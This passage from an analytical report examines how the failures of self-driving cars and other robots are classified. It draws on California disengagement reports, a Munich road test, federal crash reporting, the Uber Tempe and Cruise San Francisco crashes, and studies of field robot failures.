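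Planning fell from 32% of Apple's reports to 8%, and prediction rose from 25% to 60%. Apple's planner may have improved, but it is at least as likely that the wording changed, since Khan and colleagues noticed that prompts changed between the two years.

Other companies account for other shifts. Motional, a robotaxi developer, attributed 90% of its disengagements in 2022 and 95% in 2023 to the system. Its reports rose from 135 to 593, which accounts for about 70% of the overall increase in system reports. The share of reports about control rose from 7% to 17% while the number of reporting companies fell from 23 to 18 and new ones joined. One newcomer, the car-parts maker Bosch, wrote 45% of the distinct descriptions for 2023, mostly about control.

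Counting each distinct description once is therefore no more accurate than counting reports. It gives less weight to Apple, which reused its descriptions, and more to Bosch, which varied its wording. The driving also changed: about 60% of the 2022 disengagements with a recorded location happened on city streets, compared with only 24% of those in 2023.

### Do the control entries describe physics?

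On the narrower definition, a dynamics failure would normally show up only in the control category. Of the 1,684 control reports in the two years, 692 concern lane keeping, 330 braking and 263 speed control. The remaining labels are equally general, such as "maneuver issue" and "maintaining desired path". No label refers to tyre grip, the vehicle's load or a delay in the brakes.

These labels describe only symptoms. In one description that Ward reproduces, the driver took over because the car was too close to a lane boundary. The stated root cause is "object, lane detection or other issue", and the conditions include dry roads, although the symptom sounds like a control problem.

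Ward's word counts suggest that many descriptions are more about the driver than the car. The word "pedal" occurs 101 times in the 312 distinct descriptions he extracted from the 2023 reports. Judging by the words that go with it, the driver pressed the accelerator in about 65 of those cases and the brake in 36.

A driver who presses the accelerator presumably thinks the car is going too slowly. The car may have braked for an object that wasn't there, which is a perception failure. Its planner may have left a needlessly large gap, which is a decision failure. Or the motor may have delivered less power than the software commanded, which is a dynamics failure.

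The 11% therefore doesn't measure how often a vehicle moved differently than its software predicted. That share could be close to zero. It could also be larger than the control entries suggest, because a brake that responded badly might be listed under hardware.

### Other studies of the California reports

Studies of other years give different shares, partly because they use different categories. *Exploring the Who, What, When, Where, and Why of Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, 2020) started with 159,840 disengagements from September 2014 to November 2018. It classified only 5,731 of them, according to the summary by Khan and colleagues. It dropped about 147,000 reports from two companies because every takeover by a driver had the same entry, "operator takeover". It also dropped planned tests, events in parking facilities, reports without an identifiable cause,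 and cases where the vehicle had left its operational design domain, so its count leaves out some environment changes.

*Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) keeps "operator takeover" as a cause of disengagement. It is the largest category, at 39% of the 39,273 records from 2018 to 2022, but it identifies only who acted. Three companies (Toyota Research Institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz) filed 61% of the records.

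Khan and colleagues also summarise an analysis of more than 2,500 disengagement reports from 2021. It separated faults from functional insufficiencies, in which nothing is broken but the system does not perform well enough, and then sorted the insufficiencies by type. Insufficiencies caused 69% of the disengagements and faults caused 14%. In the rest, the cause was unclear or the system correctly handed over control by itself.

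| Study | Records from | Reports used | Perception | Planning | Control | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boggs and colleagues | 2014–2018 | 5,731 | 21% | 35% | 7% | Software and hardware 26%; environment and other road users 12% |
| Kohanpour and colleagues | 2018–2022 | 39,273 | 10% | 17% | 16% | Operator takeover 39%; environment and other road users 16%; hardware and software 2% |
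| Analysis of the 2021 reports (shares of insufficiencies only) | 2021 | Over 2,500 | 50%, including localization, maps and prediction | 43% | No such category | Traffic rules 6%; operational design domain 1% |
| Khan and colleagues | 2022–2023 | 14,617 | 17% | 21% | 11% | Prediction 24%; system 17%; localization 9%; outside factors 1% |
| Ward | 2023 | 6,584 | No total | No total | No total | Wrong prediction leading to a poor plan 29% |

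Perception errors account for 10% to 21% of disengagements in the three studies that report them separately. Some of that spread comes from how the studies treat takeovers. If Kohanpour and colleagues had left out disengagements labelled "operator takeover", as Boggs and colleagues largely did, the shares would rise to 16% for perception, 28% for planning and 26% for control.

The rows are even harder to compare because the studies classify the behavior of other road users differently. Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in and the test driver brakes. Boggs and colleagues would probably put this event in their category for the environment and other road users. Khan and colleagues could put it under prediction, or under factors outside the driving system if the other car broke the law. The analysis of the 2021 reports would put it in a "world model" category, which includes both wrong forecasts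 of another car's path and missed objects. The 50% in that row therefore does not show that sensing caused half of the disengagements.

The category assigned to localization errors also varies. Boggs and colleagues list "vehicle localization and planning" under planning, so a car that misjudged its own position could have been counted as making a planning error.

Ward's figure for prediction in the 2023 reports (29%) is close to that of Khan and colleagues (31%), but this shows only that they read the same phrase from Apple. Some later papers also confuse the studies. For example, Skokan and Mareček attribute the sample of 5,731 to Khan and colleagues.

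The main problem is that drivers don't always know or record the cause of a disengagement, and better text analysis can't recover a cause that isn't in the report. Khan and colleagues had Gemini Pro, a Google language model, classify the 2023 reports using examples from 2022. Its category matched the researchers' for 95% of the reports but only 78% of the distinct descriptions, so much of its apparent accuracy came from repeated descriptions. Skokan and Mareček describe a system by Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021) that extracts causes and effects from the reports about as well as a person can. Ward mentions a project that tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios and found that many lacked the information to reconstruct what had happened, which oracle substitution requires.

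### A road test with vehicle logs

*Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests* (Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence, though from far less driving. The team, at the Technical University of Munich, tested a Volkswagen van running an adapted version of Autoware, an open-source driving system. The 9.9-kilometre route included city streets, a rural road and a stretch of highway, with 13 traffic lights and two roundabouts. Over four days in September 2025, the van made 26 rides and drove 236 kilometres autonomously. It had 30 disengagements, about one every eight kilometres.

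The team recorded the main inputs and outputs of each module. An expert then reviewed the recordings, worked out the chain of events before each disengagement, and named one primary cause.

| Primary cause | Disengagements | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 12 | The software lost an object it had been tracking (8) or misread a traffic light (4) |
| Planning | 8 | The van got stuck behind vehicles standing in its lane (6) or reacted too late to traffic hidden by another vehicle (2) |
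| Human | 6 | The driver took over although the van was driving safely and legally |
| Hardware | 3 | The connection between the software and the vehicle failed |
| Localization | 1 | The estimated position drifted by about two metres |
| Control | 0 | |

In one of these cases, the software detected a bus directly ahead and then lost it, and the planner accelerated as if the space were free. A safety driver filling in a California form might have written that the car accelerated towards a bus. An analyst could easily have classified that as a control or planning error, although the recordings show that the error began in perception.

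The traffic-light errors show how a good component can still cause frequent takeovers. The van passed 312 of 316 lights (98.7%) without a disengagement. In three of the four failures, the software misclassified a red light as green or off, and in the fourth it failed to recognise a green light. The route had 13 lights, so if errors are independent, about 15% of trips would include at least one such failure.

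Even with recordings, classifying the failures depends on a few conventions. In one of the two cases of hidden traffic, the van was turning left across the path of an oncoming car that it couldn't see behind a bus. Seegert and colleagues blame planning, because the perception software reported everything the sensors could detect and the planner made no allowance for what might be out of sight. That seems right if the remedy is to approach such a turn more slowly. But the van also had no estimate of a car that was there, and counting every missing object as a perception failure would raise the number of perception cases from 12 to 14.

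In the six cases of standing vehicles, Autoware could not tell a car waiting in a queue from one parked in the lane, so the van stayed behind both. Seegert and colleagues call this a planning failure, but it also involves predicting whether the other vehicle will move. On the broader definition of dynamics, the six cases could therefore count as dynamics failures, which would raise the share of dynamics failures from zero to 20%.

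Two of the three hardware failures happened while the van was steering, and it nearly hit the edge of the road. The cause was a lost connection, so hardware is the better label, although these failures resemble dynamics failures because the van did not move as the software had commanded.

There is a case for excluding the six unnecessary takeovers, because nothing in the driving system failed. They do reflect the driver's trust in the system, since five of them happened as the van approached an object it had detected. Without the six, perception accounts for 12 of 24 disengagements, or 13 with the localization error. Waymo's method of simulating what would have happened if the driver had not taken over would presumably have removed the same six.

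Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 30 runs from roughly 25% to 58%. The sample contained no control failures, but they could still account for nearly 10% of all disengagements on such drives. If their true share were 10%, a sample of 30 would contain none about 4% of the time.

These calculations understate the uncertainty because they treat the 30 events as independent. The events were not independent, since the van drove the same route repeatedly and all six cases of standing vehicles occurred on the final section. The team also left out two rides because it knew that the object detection based on lidar, a laser scanner, was not working. Including those rides might have increased the share of sensing problems.

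The conditions also made dynamics failures less likely. Disengagements were concentrated at low speeds and happened in sunny, cloudy or lightly rainy weather. The test contains no evidence about ice or emergency braking at highway speed.

Seegert and colleagues' figure for perception, 40%, is about twice the highest in the California studies that report perception separately, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 25%, is above all of them. This is a poor match, although they say that their proportions roughly match those in the California studies. Better records may explain part of the difference, because an expert with recordings can trace a strange manoeuvre back to a lost object, which can't be done from a one-sentence description. Another possible explanation is that the Munich van ran prototype software with different weaknesses. To separate the two explanations, someone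 would have to classify the same disengagements twice, once from the driver's description and once from the logs.

### What will replace the disengagement report

California has dropped disengagements as a measure. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the adoption of new rules on 28 April 2026, some of which take effect later. Companies will report system failures, hard braking and immobilized vehicles, along with collisions and mileage. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that these duties vary with the type of permit and whether the vehicle needs a driver. The DMV said it dropped disengagements because they gave no "meaningful safety insights". Companies and other interested parties had argued that the old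 reports included too many routine takeovers.

The new unit, a system failure, is narrower than a disengagement. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as a malfunction in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle that prevents the system from reliably performing its share of the driving. For tests with a driver, the company has to report a failure only if the driver takes over in response. Of the Munich disengagements, the three lost connections would still count, but the six unnecessary takeovers would not.

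It's much less clear whether the new reports would include the lost bus, or the van waiting behind a parked car. The van's planner worked as programmed. The definition mentions situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which might cover both cases if read broadly. But if "malfunction" is read strictly, the new reports would leave out most functional insufficiencies, the category that includes most perception and decision failures. In the 2021 reports, functional insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did.

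Hard braking will be easier to compare across companies because they can all measure it the same way, whatever their drivers write. As proposed in February 2026, the rule covers test vehicles on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. It applies when a vehicle brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second of speed. But these measurements don't show whether the vehicle braked for a real bus or for one it falsely detected.

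## What do crash investigations and recalls find?

*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) cites two estimates of the share of disengagements that ended in a crash during the early years of testing in California, 0.5% and 0.8%. Crash records therefore leave out nearly every error that a safety driver corrected in time. They also include many collisions in which the automated vehicle may have done nothing wrong. They are still useful because investigators sometimes get the vehicle's full logs and can trace a failure second by second.

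Song and colleagues studied 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the vehicle was driving itself until the collision or until a takeover shortly before it. Of these crashes, 62% were rear-end collisions. The automated vehicle was standing still in 41%, so the other party must have hit it in those cases. In the federal study of disengagements, factors outside the driving system accounted for only about 1% of disengagements.

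A driver who hits a stopped car from behind is usually at fault, but the stopped car's software may have failed too, for example by braking for an object that wasn't there. The sequence of events, a stop followed by a rear-end collision, is the same whether the software made such an error or stopped properly at a red light.

Cruise filed 57% of the reports in this sample and Waymo 37%, although Waymo had driven about three times as far. The mix of crashes therefore depends heavily on where and how Cruise tested its cars.

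### What the federal crash reports record

NHTSA has collected crash reports from companies across the United States since 2021. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), require a company to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company has five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a tow-away or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It reports other crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved, or the automated vehicle struck another vehicle or object.

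The $1,000 threshold excludes minor bumps in which someone else hits the automated vehicle. Such bumps probably made up much of the earlier data, so the share of reported crashes in which the automated vehicle hit something likely rose when the rule took effect in June 2025, even if nobody's driving changed.

The published files contain little about causes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, lists their main contents as the company and vehicle, the month, the surface conditions, the object involved, any police investigation and a narrative. An analyst has to rely on the narrative to learn why a crash happened, but the company can ask NHTSA to keep parts of it confidential, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. The last of these would be the most direct evidence of an environment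 change.

The first report may also be incomplete, because a company has to file it even if it hasn't verified the facts. The company must update a five-day report when it receives materially new information about certain fields, but it doesn't have to look for more. Surface conditions are not among those fields, so a company that later learned of ice on the road would have to add it only if it materially changed the narrative.

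Companies don't report mileage or fleet size under the order, so the data can't give a crash rate. In a May 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the reports as basic information for deciding which crashes to follow up on, so the reports don't need to show what caused a crash.

In February, NHTSA (2026) presented slides that sort 127 frontal crashes of automated vehicles by "contributing factors", which include debris, chains and cables, automatic gate arms, animals, pedestrians and parked vehicles. These are mostly the things that the vehicles hit, so little can be inferred from them about why the crashes happened.

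In one narrative on the slides, a piece of debris lodged in a wheel well and caught fire as the vehicle drove on. The software may have missed the debris, which would be a perception failure. It may instead have detected the debris and classified it as safe to drive over, which could be a perception failure or a decision failure, depending on whether it estimated the size correctly. An analyst might also call the debris an environment change, though debris is not a new condition on public roads.

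### The pedestrian death in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had much better evidence about a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber gave investigators the recorded data, including the software's classifications of her and its predictions of her path.

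The sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the SUV was about 110 metres away. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, except for the last row, which comes from WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
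| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the SUV's path |

The sensors followed her across the road for several seconds, but each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Those positions would have shown that she was crossing. The software instead treated her as stationary or assumed that she would do what objects of the new class normally do, such as follow a lane.

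A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could still have prevented the crash. At that point, the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane, and the SUV was still 47 to 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation from these limits gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres from 44.6 mph, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

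By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such an emergency because Uber was worried about false alarms. If the collision was still unavoidable after that second, the software would alert the operator and slow the vehicle gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

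Uber's engineers made this decision, and it probably made the impact worse. Braking within the software's limits would have slowed the SUV by about 8 mph in 1.2 seconds. Police estimated that the SUV could have braked at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have slowed it by about 24 mph in the same time. The software therefore limited braking more than the tyres or the road did.

The NTSB also blamed the people supervising the vehicle. The operator was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, and the NTSB found Uber's safety culture inadequate.

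The driving system's failure seems best described as a perception failure, because it began with a wrong and unstable classification of the pedestrian. The case for calling it a prediction failure is nearly as strong, because the software had her approximate position throughout, and her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing even if it had never classified her as a person. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes. Stable classification might also have worked, since the software could predict a mid-block crossing for someone it continuously classified as a pedestrian.

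A gap in the design describes the problem better than a change in the environment, though an analyst could argue for the latter. WNYC quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", yet people on foot were an ordinary part of the place Uber had chosen for its tests. The SUV was on its second lap of an established test route, and a one-day count on that stretch of road later recorded 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists, though a nearby concert may have raised the numbers.

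### The first impact in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled forward with her underneath. The impact and the dragging need separate explanations, because the robotaxi could have hit her without dragging her.

Cruise and General Motors commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Neither report assessed Cruise's safety engineering practices. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and judged the driving system more harshly than the companies' investigators had.

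The pedestrian entered the crosswalk 7.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time, and it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed in front of it. Koopman argues that accelerating may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

The pedestrian then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. By 4.8 seconds before its impact, the robotaxi had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision between them, but its software didn't account for that possibility.

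The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. About a second later, the robotaxi stopped tracking her and from then on recognised her only intermittently. She entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided any contact. The robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later, after covering roughly two-thirds of that distance, in response to an unidentified obstacle rather than a tracked pedestrian.

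News coverage of Exponent's report gave a different impression. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the Cruise car had accurately detected, classified and tracked both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and that the Nissan had caused the impact by launching her into the Cruise car's path. The tracking was accurate for most of the approach but not during the last two seconds, so a summary of the whole approach can leave out this important failure.

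Cruise employees called it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such a collision. They have a point, because a person thrown off another car moves very differently from someone walking. But a car can slow down after seeing a collision in the next lane without predicting the pedestrian's exact path. Exponent thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

The first error was therefore a failure to predict how the other two road users might interact. The lost track is also a strong candidate for the decisive error, because the car could still have avoided her after failing to predict the first collision. Perception might be the better label under the rule that picks the first decisive error. However, a continuous track might not have made the software brake half a second sooner.

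Legal fault is separate from whether the robotaxi's software worked as well as it should have. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, records that the police considered the Nissan driver "most at fault" and also cited the pedestrian.

### The dragging and the recall

After hitting the pedestrian, the robotaxi stopped for about a twentieth of a second and then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Its collision software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. The software located the impact from the latest tracking data, but the pedestrian had been too close to the car for the lidar to detect all of her.

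An error about the car's location also contributed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes it this way, but Koopman calls it a mapping error. The difference affects a count of causes, because a wrong position estimate is a perception failure, while an outdated map would point to an environment change.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and one wheel began to spin. The Autopian quotes Quinn Emanuel's explanation that the car's diagnostics attributed the imbalance between the wheels to a failed speed sensor, so the system shut down and the car stopped. Without that mistaken diagnosis, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

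An automatic analysis of the log could easily misclassify this event as a hardware fault, because of the sensor warning, or as a dynamics failure, because the wheel turned faster than the car moved. Exponent found no hardware or software fault. The wheel slip was a consequence of the accident and reduced the harm.

Cruise recalled its driving software in November 2023. According to NHTSA's account of the recall, Cruise explained that after some collisions the software could make the car "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary". According to the logs, a wrong estimate of the impact came before this action, so perception failure is a better label than decision failure. Someone who had only the recall notice would probably choose decision failure, because the notice describes a wrong action.

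Koopman's account also supports the decision label. The car had recently been tracking a pedestrian, had detected another vehicle hitting her and had then hit something itself. He argues that it should at least have waited for a remote operator's approval before moving. That rule would have kept the car still even though its software misidentified the impact location. Accurate detection of a person under the car could also have kept it still, so either fix might have prevented the dragging.

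This case also shows why the first account of a crash is a poor basis for classifying it. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff, who didn't yet know about the dragging, drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 a.m. Cruise's leaders later acknowledged that they hadn't explained it in their first meetings with regulators, although they said they had tried to show a video of the whole event. An analyst who relied on the midnight statement would have missed the failure that led to the recall.

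### How many causes can be counted?

The March 2023 collision between a Cruise car and an articulated bus, described earlier, also led to a recall. The software had predicted the bus's motion from the expected behaviour of its hidden front section. This collision, the death in Tempe and the two parts of the October crash make four failures.

| Failure | Best label | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
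| Uber, Tempe | Perception: unstable classification | Prediction: the software discarded her earlier positions |
| Cruise, articulated bus | Prediction: wrong forecast for the bus | Perception: the rear section hid the front one |
| Cruise, first impact in October | Prediction: no allowance for a collision in the next lane | Perception: the software lost track of the pedestrian |
| Cruise, dragging | Perception: wrong location of the impact | Decision: the car moved without a check |

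In the middle column, two failures are labelled perception and two are labelled prediction. An analyst free to choose either label for each failure could attribute anywhere from none to all four to perception. Prediction failures count as dynamics failures only under the broader definition, which includes the behaviour of other road users. Under either set of labels, none of the four began because a vehicle responded wrongly to its own commands.

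In three of the four failures, the software had useful information at one moment and failed to use it later. Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, and Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian it had followed for more than half a minute. Cruise's software had also detected both sections of the bus before one hid the other. Scoring object detection on single images would miss this kind of error, because the objects were detectable in many frames.

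These failures are not a representative sample. They involve only two companies, and most became public because of serious injuries or recalls. The systems also date from 2018 and 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how often current software makes the same mistakes.

### Crashes caused by friction, brakes or steering

These three cases include no vehicle-dynamics failures, but that is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Even if one crash in five began with poor grip or a faulty brake or steering response, a random sample of three crashes would include no such crash about half the time. These three also weren't a random sample, and the conditions in Tempe made such a failure unlikely.

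The Tempe investigation rules out a dynamics cause for that crash. The road was dry, the NTSB found no defect in the brakes, tyres or other major mechanical systems, and police estimated that the car could have braked much harder than its software allowed. To identify a crash that began with poor grip, investigators would need the same kind of information, plus the deceleration the software expected and the deceleration the vehicle achieved.

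Without these measurements, a low-friction crash can look like a perception error. Suppose a robotaxi detects a stopped car in time and brakes, but slides into it on wet leaves. The crash report might record a frontal collision with a stationary vehicle. An analyst would reasonably suspect late detection unless the narrative mentioned the leaves or the braking.

A statistical analysis of California crashes by Leilabadi and Schmidt, summarised by Song and colleagues, linked poor road surfaces to more severe damage to automated vehicles. This doesn't show how many crashes the surface caused, because a slippery road can also worsen a collision that began with a missed object or a bad decision.

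Counting crashes over a longer period is harder because the reporting forms have changed. California added weather, lighting and road surface to its collision form only in 2017. Companies may not know the surface conditions when they file their first federal report on a crash. A search for words such as "ice" or "skid" could therefore find some relevant crashes, but couldn't establish the total.

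Test conditions also affect the count. Uber allowed testing on wet roads but excluded heavy rain, heavy snow and roads with accumulated snow. Such limits may prevent dynamics failures without improving the software's model of braking. If a company lifts them, its earlier crash record will be a poor guide to later failures.

### Comparison with human drivers

An older study of human drivers found that low friction played a substantial role in crashes. According to Khan and colleagues, researchers for the US government individually examined 1,183 reports of nine types of crash from 1991 to 1993. They weighted the results by severity to better match the national pattern.

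| Primary cause | Share of crashes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition error | 44% | Inattention, looking without seeing, an obstructed view |
| Decision error | 23% | Tailgating, speeding, misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed |
| Impairment | 14% | Alcohol or drugs, drowsiness, illness |
| Erratic action | 8% | Loss of control, a deliberate unsafe act |
| Low-friction surface | About 8% | Water, snow, ice |
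| Vehicle defect | About 3% | Tyres, brakes, steering, engine |

The share of human drivers' crashes caused by recognition errors, about 44%, isn't a reliable estimate of the share of robotaxi crashes that perception failures will cause. Recognition errors include inattention, such as checking a phone while driving, which isn't a problem for software. Software can also make errors that people rarely make, such as repeatedly switching an object's classification between vehicle and bicycle. Khan and colleagues expect automated vehicles to share some types of error with human drivers and to add new ones.

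The categories also differ. The human study counts a misjudged speed as a decision error, but a robotaxi that misjudged another car's current speed would have a perception failure. "Loss of control" could include both a driver who steered badly and a car that responded unexpectedly. An analyst would need the original case files to convert the old shares to the new categories.

Even with the same categories, recording only a primary cause for each crash would often leave out other causes. Song and colleagues cite an earlier study of 2,000 human-driver crashes in which half had more than one cause. If a driver speeds on a wet road and slides, both the decision to speed and the low friction contribute, but only one can be the primary cause. Similarly, software errors and the operator's inattention both contributed to the Tempe crash.

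Automation would change the shares even if it left the number of low-friction crashes the same. Suppose it prevented every crash that the study of human drivers attributes to recognition errors or impairment, and no others. Of every 100 original crashes, 42 would remain, including all 8 low-friction crashes. The low-friction share would rise from 8% to 19%, although the roads and the vehicles' braking were no worse.

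Other differences could lower the share. Automated vehicles that avoid snow have fewer chances to slide on it, and modern cars have electronic stability control, which carmakers introduced after the crashes in the human study. A useful comparison would measure low-friction crashes per mile driven on slippery roads, for automated vehicles and human drivers in similar cars. The federal crash reports can't supply that rate, because companies don't have to report how many miles their vehicles drove.

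## How do robots fail in the field and in physical tests?

The crash investigations mostly traced failures to perception and prediction software. Researchers who studied other robots, from rescue machines to an underwater survey vehicle, more often blamed broken parts, radio links, programming errors and operators. Most of these causes are neither perception errors nor dynamics errors. Failures in robot-arm tests are easier to sort into those two categories because researchers often record the stage at which an attempt failed, although a missed grasp can still have several causes.

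### Early counts from rescue and military robots

Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability analysis of mobile robots*, recorded the failures of 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. The robots ran for an average of eight hours between failures and were available for work less than half the time. Among the robots used in the field, the platform accounted for 42% of failures and the control system for 29%.

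A year later, Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, reported on 15 robots over three years. The average time between failures had risen to 24 hours, and the control system was now the most common source of failures, at 32%, ahead of the mechanical platform. The change in ranking may not mean much, because the earlier 42% covers only field robots. "Control system" here refers to a subsystem, presumably the robot's computers and their software, so the 32% is not the share of failures caused by dynamics errors.

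The ranking varied even more between studies. *How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combined ten studies of unmanned ground vehicles, including the robots that searched the ruins of the World Trade Center. In one study, effectors (the parts that move the robot or act on its surroundings, such as tracks and grippers) caused 50% of the failures. In another, the control system caused 54%. Other common problems were radio links with too little range or bandwidth, and platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions.

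*Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (Carlson, 2004) applied a version of a taxonomy that first separates physical failures from human ones, then records how serious each failure was and whether someone could repair it in the field. It covered 44 example failures. Among the human failures, slips (doing the right thing badly) were more common than mistakes (choosing the wrong thing to do).

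These counts can't be converted into shares for perception and dynamics errors. Operators steered many of the robots by video, so a person did the work that perception software does in a self-driving car. If the operator misjudged the width of a gap, that would count as a human failure in the taxonomy. A bad radio link could count as either a perception or a dynamics error, though the repair is a better radio in both cases. If the video drops out, the operator loses the observation, and if a steering command is lost, the robot doesn't move as the operator expects.

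Failures of the platforms designed for a narrow range of conditions are the closest match to failures caused by an environment change. But a track that comes off in rubble would probably be counted as an effector failure, so the counts understate the role of environment changes, as the counts by software module do for cars.

### What operators and developers reported

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a US government contest in which robots supervised by remote operators performed disaster-response tasks. In *What happened at the DARPA robotics challenge finals*, Atkeson, Benzun and colleagues (2018) combined one team's observations of the 2015 finals with many teams' reports on their own runs. They concluded that reducing operator errors was the most cost-effective way to improve performance.

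That is a judgment about the cheapest fix, so operator training may be worth doing first even if operators cause only a small share of the failures. The team also thought sensors better than human senses could greatly improve performance, which suggests missing information was a serious problem too.

A survey of robot developers gives a broader view but relies on their memories. *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports 61 complete responses from 2015, mostly from university researchers. The developers rated how often different types of bug had caused their systems to fail, on a scale from "never" to "always". They rated hardware highest. The next highest were problems with configuration, coordination between components, deployment and communication between programs, and general logic errors.

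However, 10 of the 21 bugs that the developers described as typical were basic programming errors, such as memory leaks. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers notice such errors quickly and regard them as part of development, not as system failures. If so, the ratings depend on when a developer starts to count a problem as a failure.

The survey's list of causes had no category for perception. A vision program that overlooks a glass because its training images contained no glassware may have no bug, so a developer would have had trouble assigning the failure to a category. Wienke and Wrede also deliberately left out the environment, because it isn't a defect in any component. When a free-text question asked about other causes, eight respondents named the environment, more than named any other cause. The survey shows that environment changes matter to developers, but not how often they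 cause failures.

### An underwater vehicle's 445 dives

The largest of these records comes from Sentry, an autonomous underwater vehicle that the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution uses for deep-sea research. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz analysed the operators' written reports on 445 deployments, covering about 5,400 hours. They counted any departure from the plan as a failure event, even if the vehicle or its operators recovered from it.

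| Outcome | Deployments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No problem | 253 | 57% |
| Departure from the plan, but mission completed | 168 | 38% |
| Mission aborted | 24 | 5% |

These figures imply at least one failure event for every 28 hours of operation. That is close to the 24 hours between failures for the ground robots of 2004, but the definition of failure here is much wider and includes, for example, changes of plan because of the weather.

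Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7, labelled the reports, and the researchers resolved the disagreements. The models' labels matched fully on 264 of 387 classifications (68%). Each failure could be given only one cause: hardware, software, environment or human error. Hardware was the most common, but no cause accounted for a majority. Thierauf and Scheutz don't publish the share for each cause.

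Assigning a failure to a single category can hide its other causes, as one dive by Sentry shows. A methane sensor mounted on the outside of the vehicle created more drag on one side than the other. Above 0.6 metres per second, Sentry became hard to control and wandered from its planned lines. In this report's terms, this is a dynamics failure, because the vehicle responded to its thrusters differently than its controller assumed. Under the four-way scheme, an analyst could choose hardware because of the sensor's drag, software because the controller didn't compensate, or human error because somebody mounted the sensor there.

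Labelling a failure as hardware can likewise hide a perception failure. In several cases, Sentry's navigation sensors stopped giving sensible readings, so its position estimate was wrong. That is a perception failure, but it began with a faulty instrument, so better estimation software might not have helped.

Thierauf and Scheutz believe their set of robot failures is the largest published. It comes from a single vehicle with expert operators, so it is weak evidence about fleets of delivery robots or humanoids in factories. A warehouse operator may well have far more data, but unless it publishes reports, outsiders can't check how it divides failures by cause.

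### Failures by stage in tests of robot arms

Laboratory tests leave out much of the wear and weather that affect field robots, but in them researchers know exactly what the robot was supposed to do and can record the stage at which it failed.

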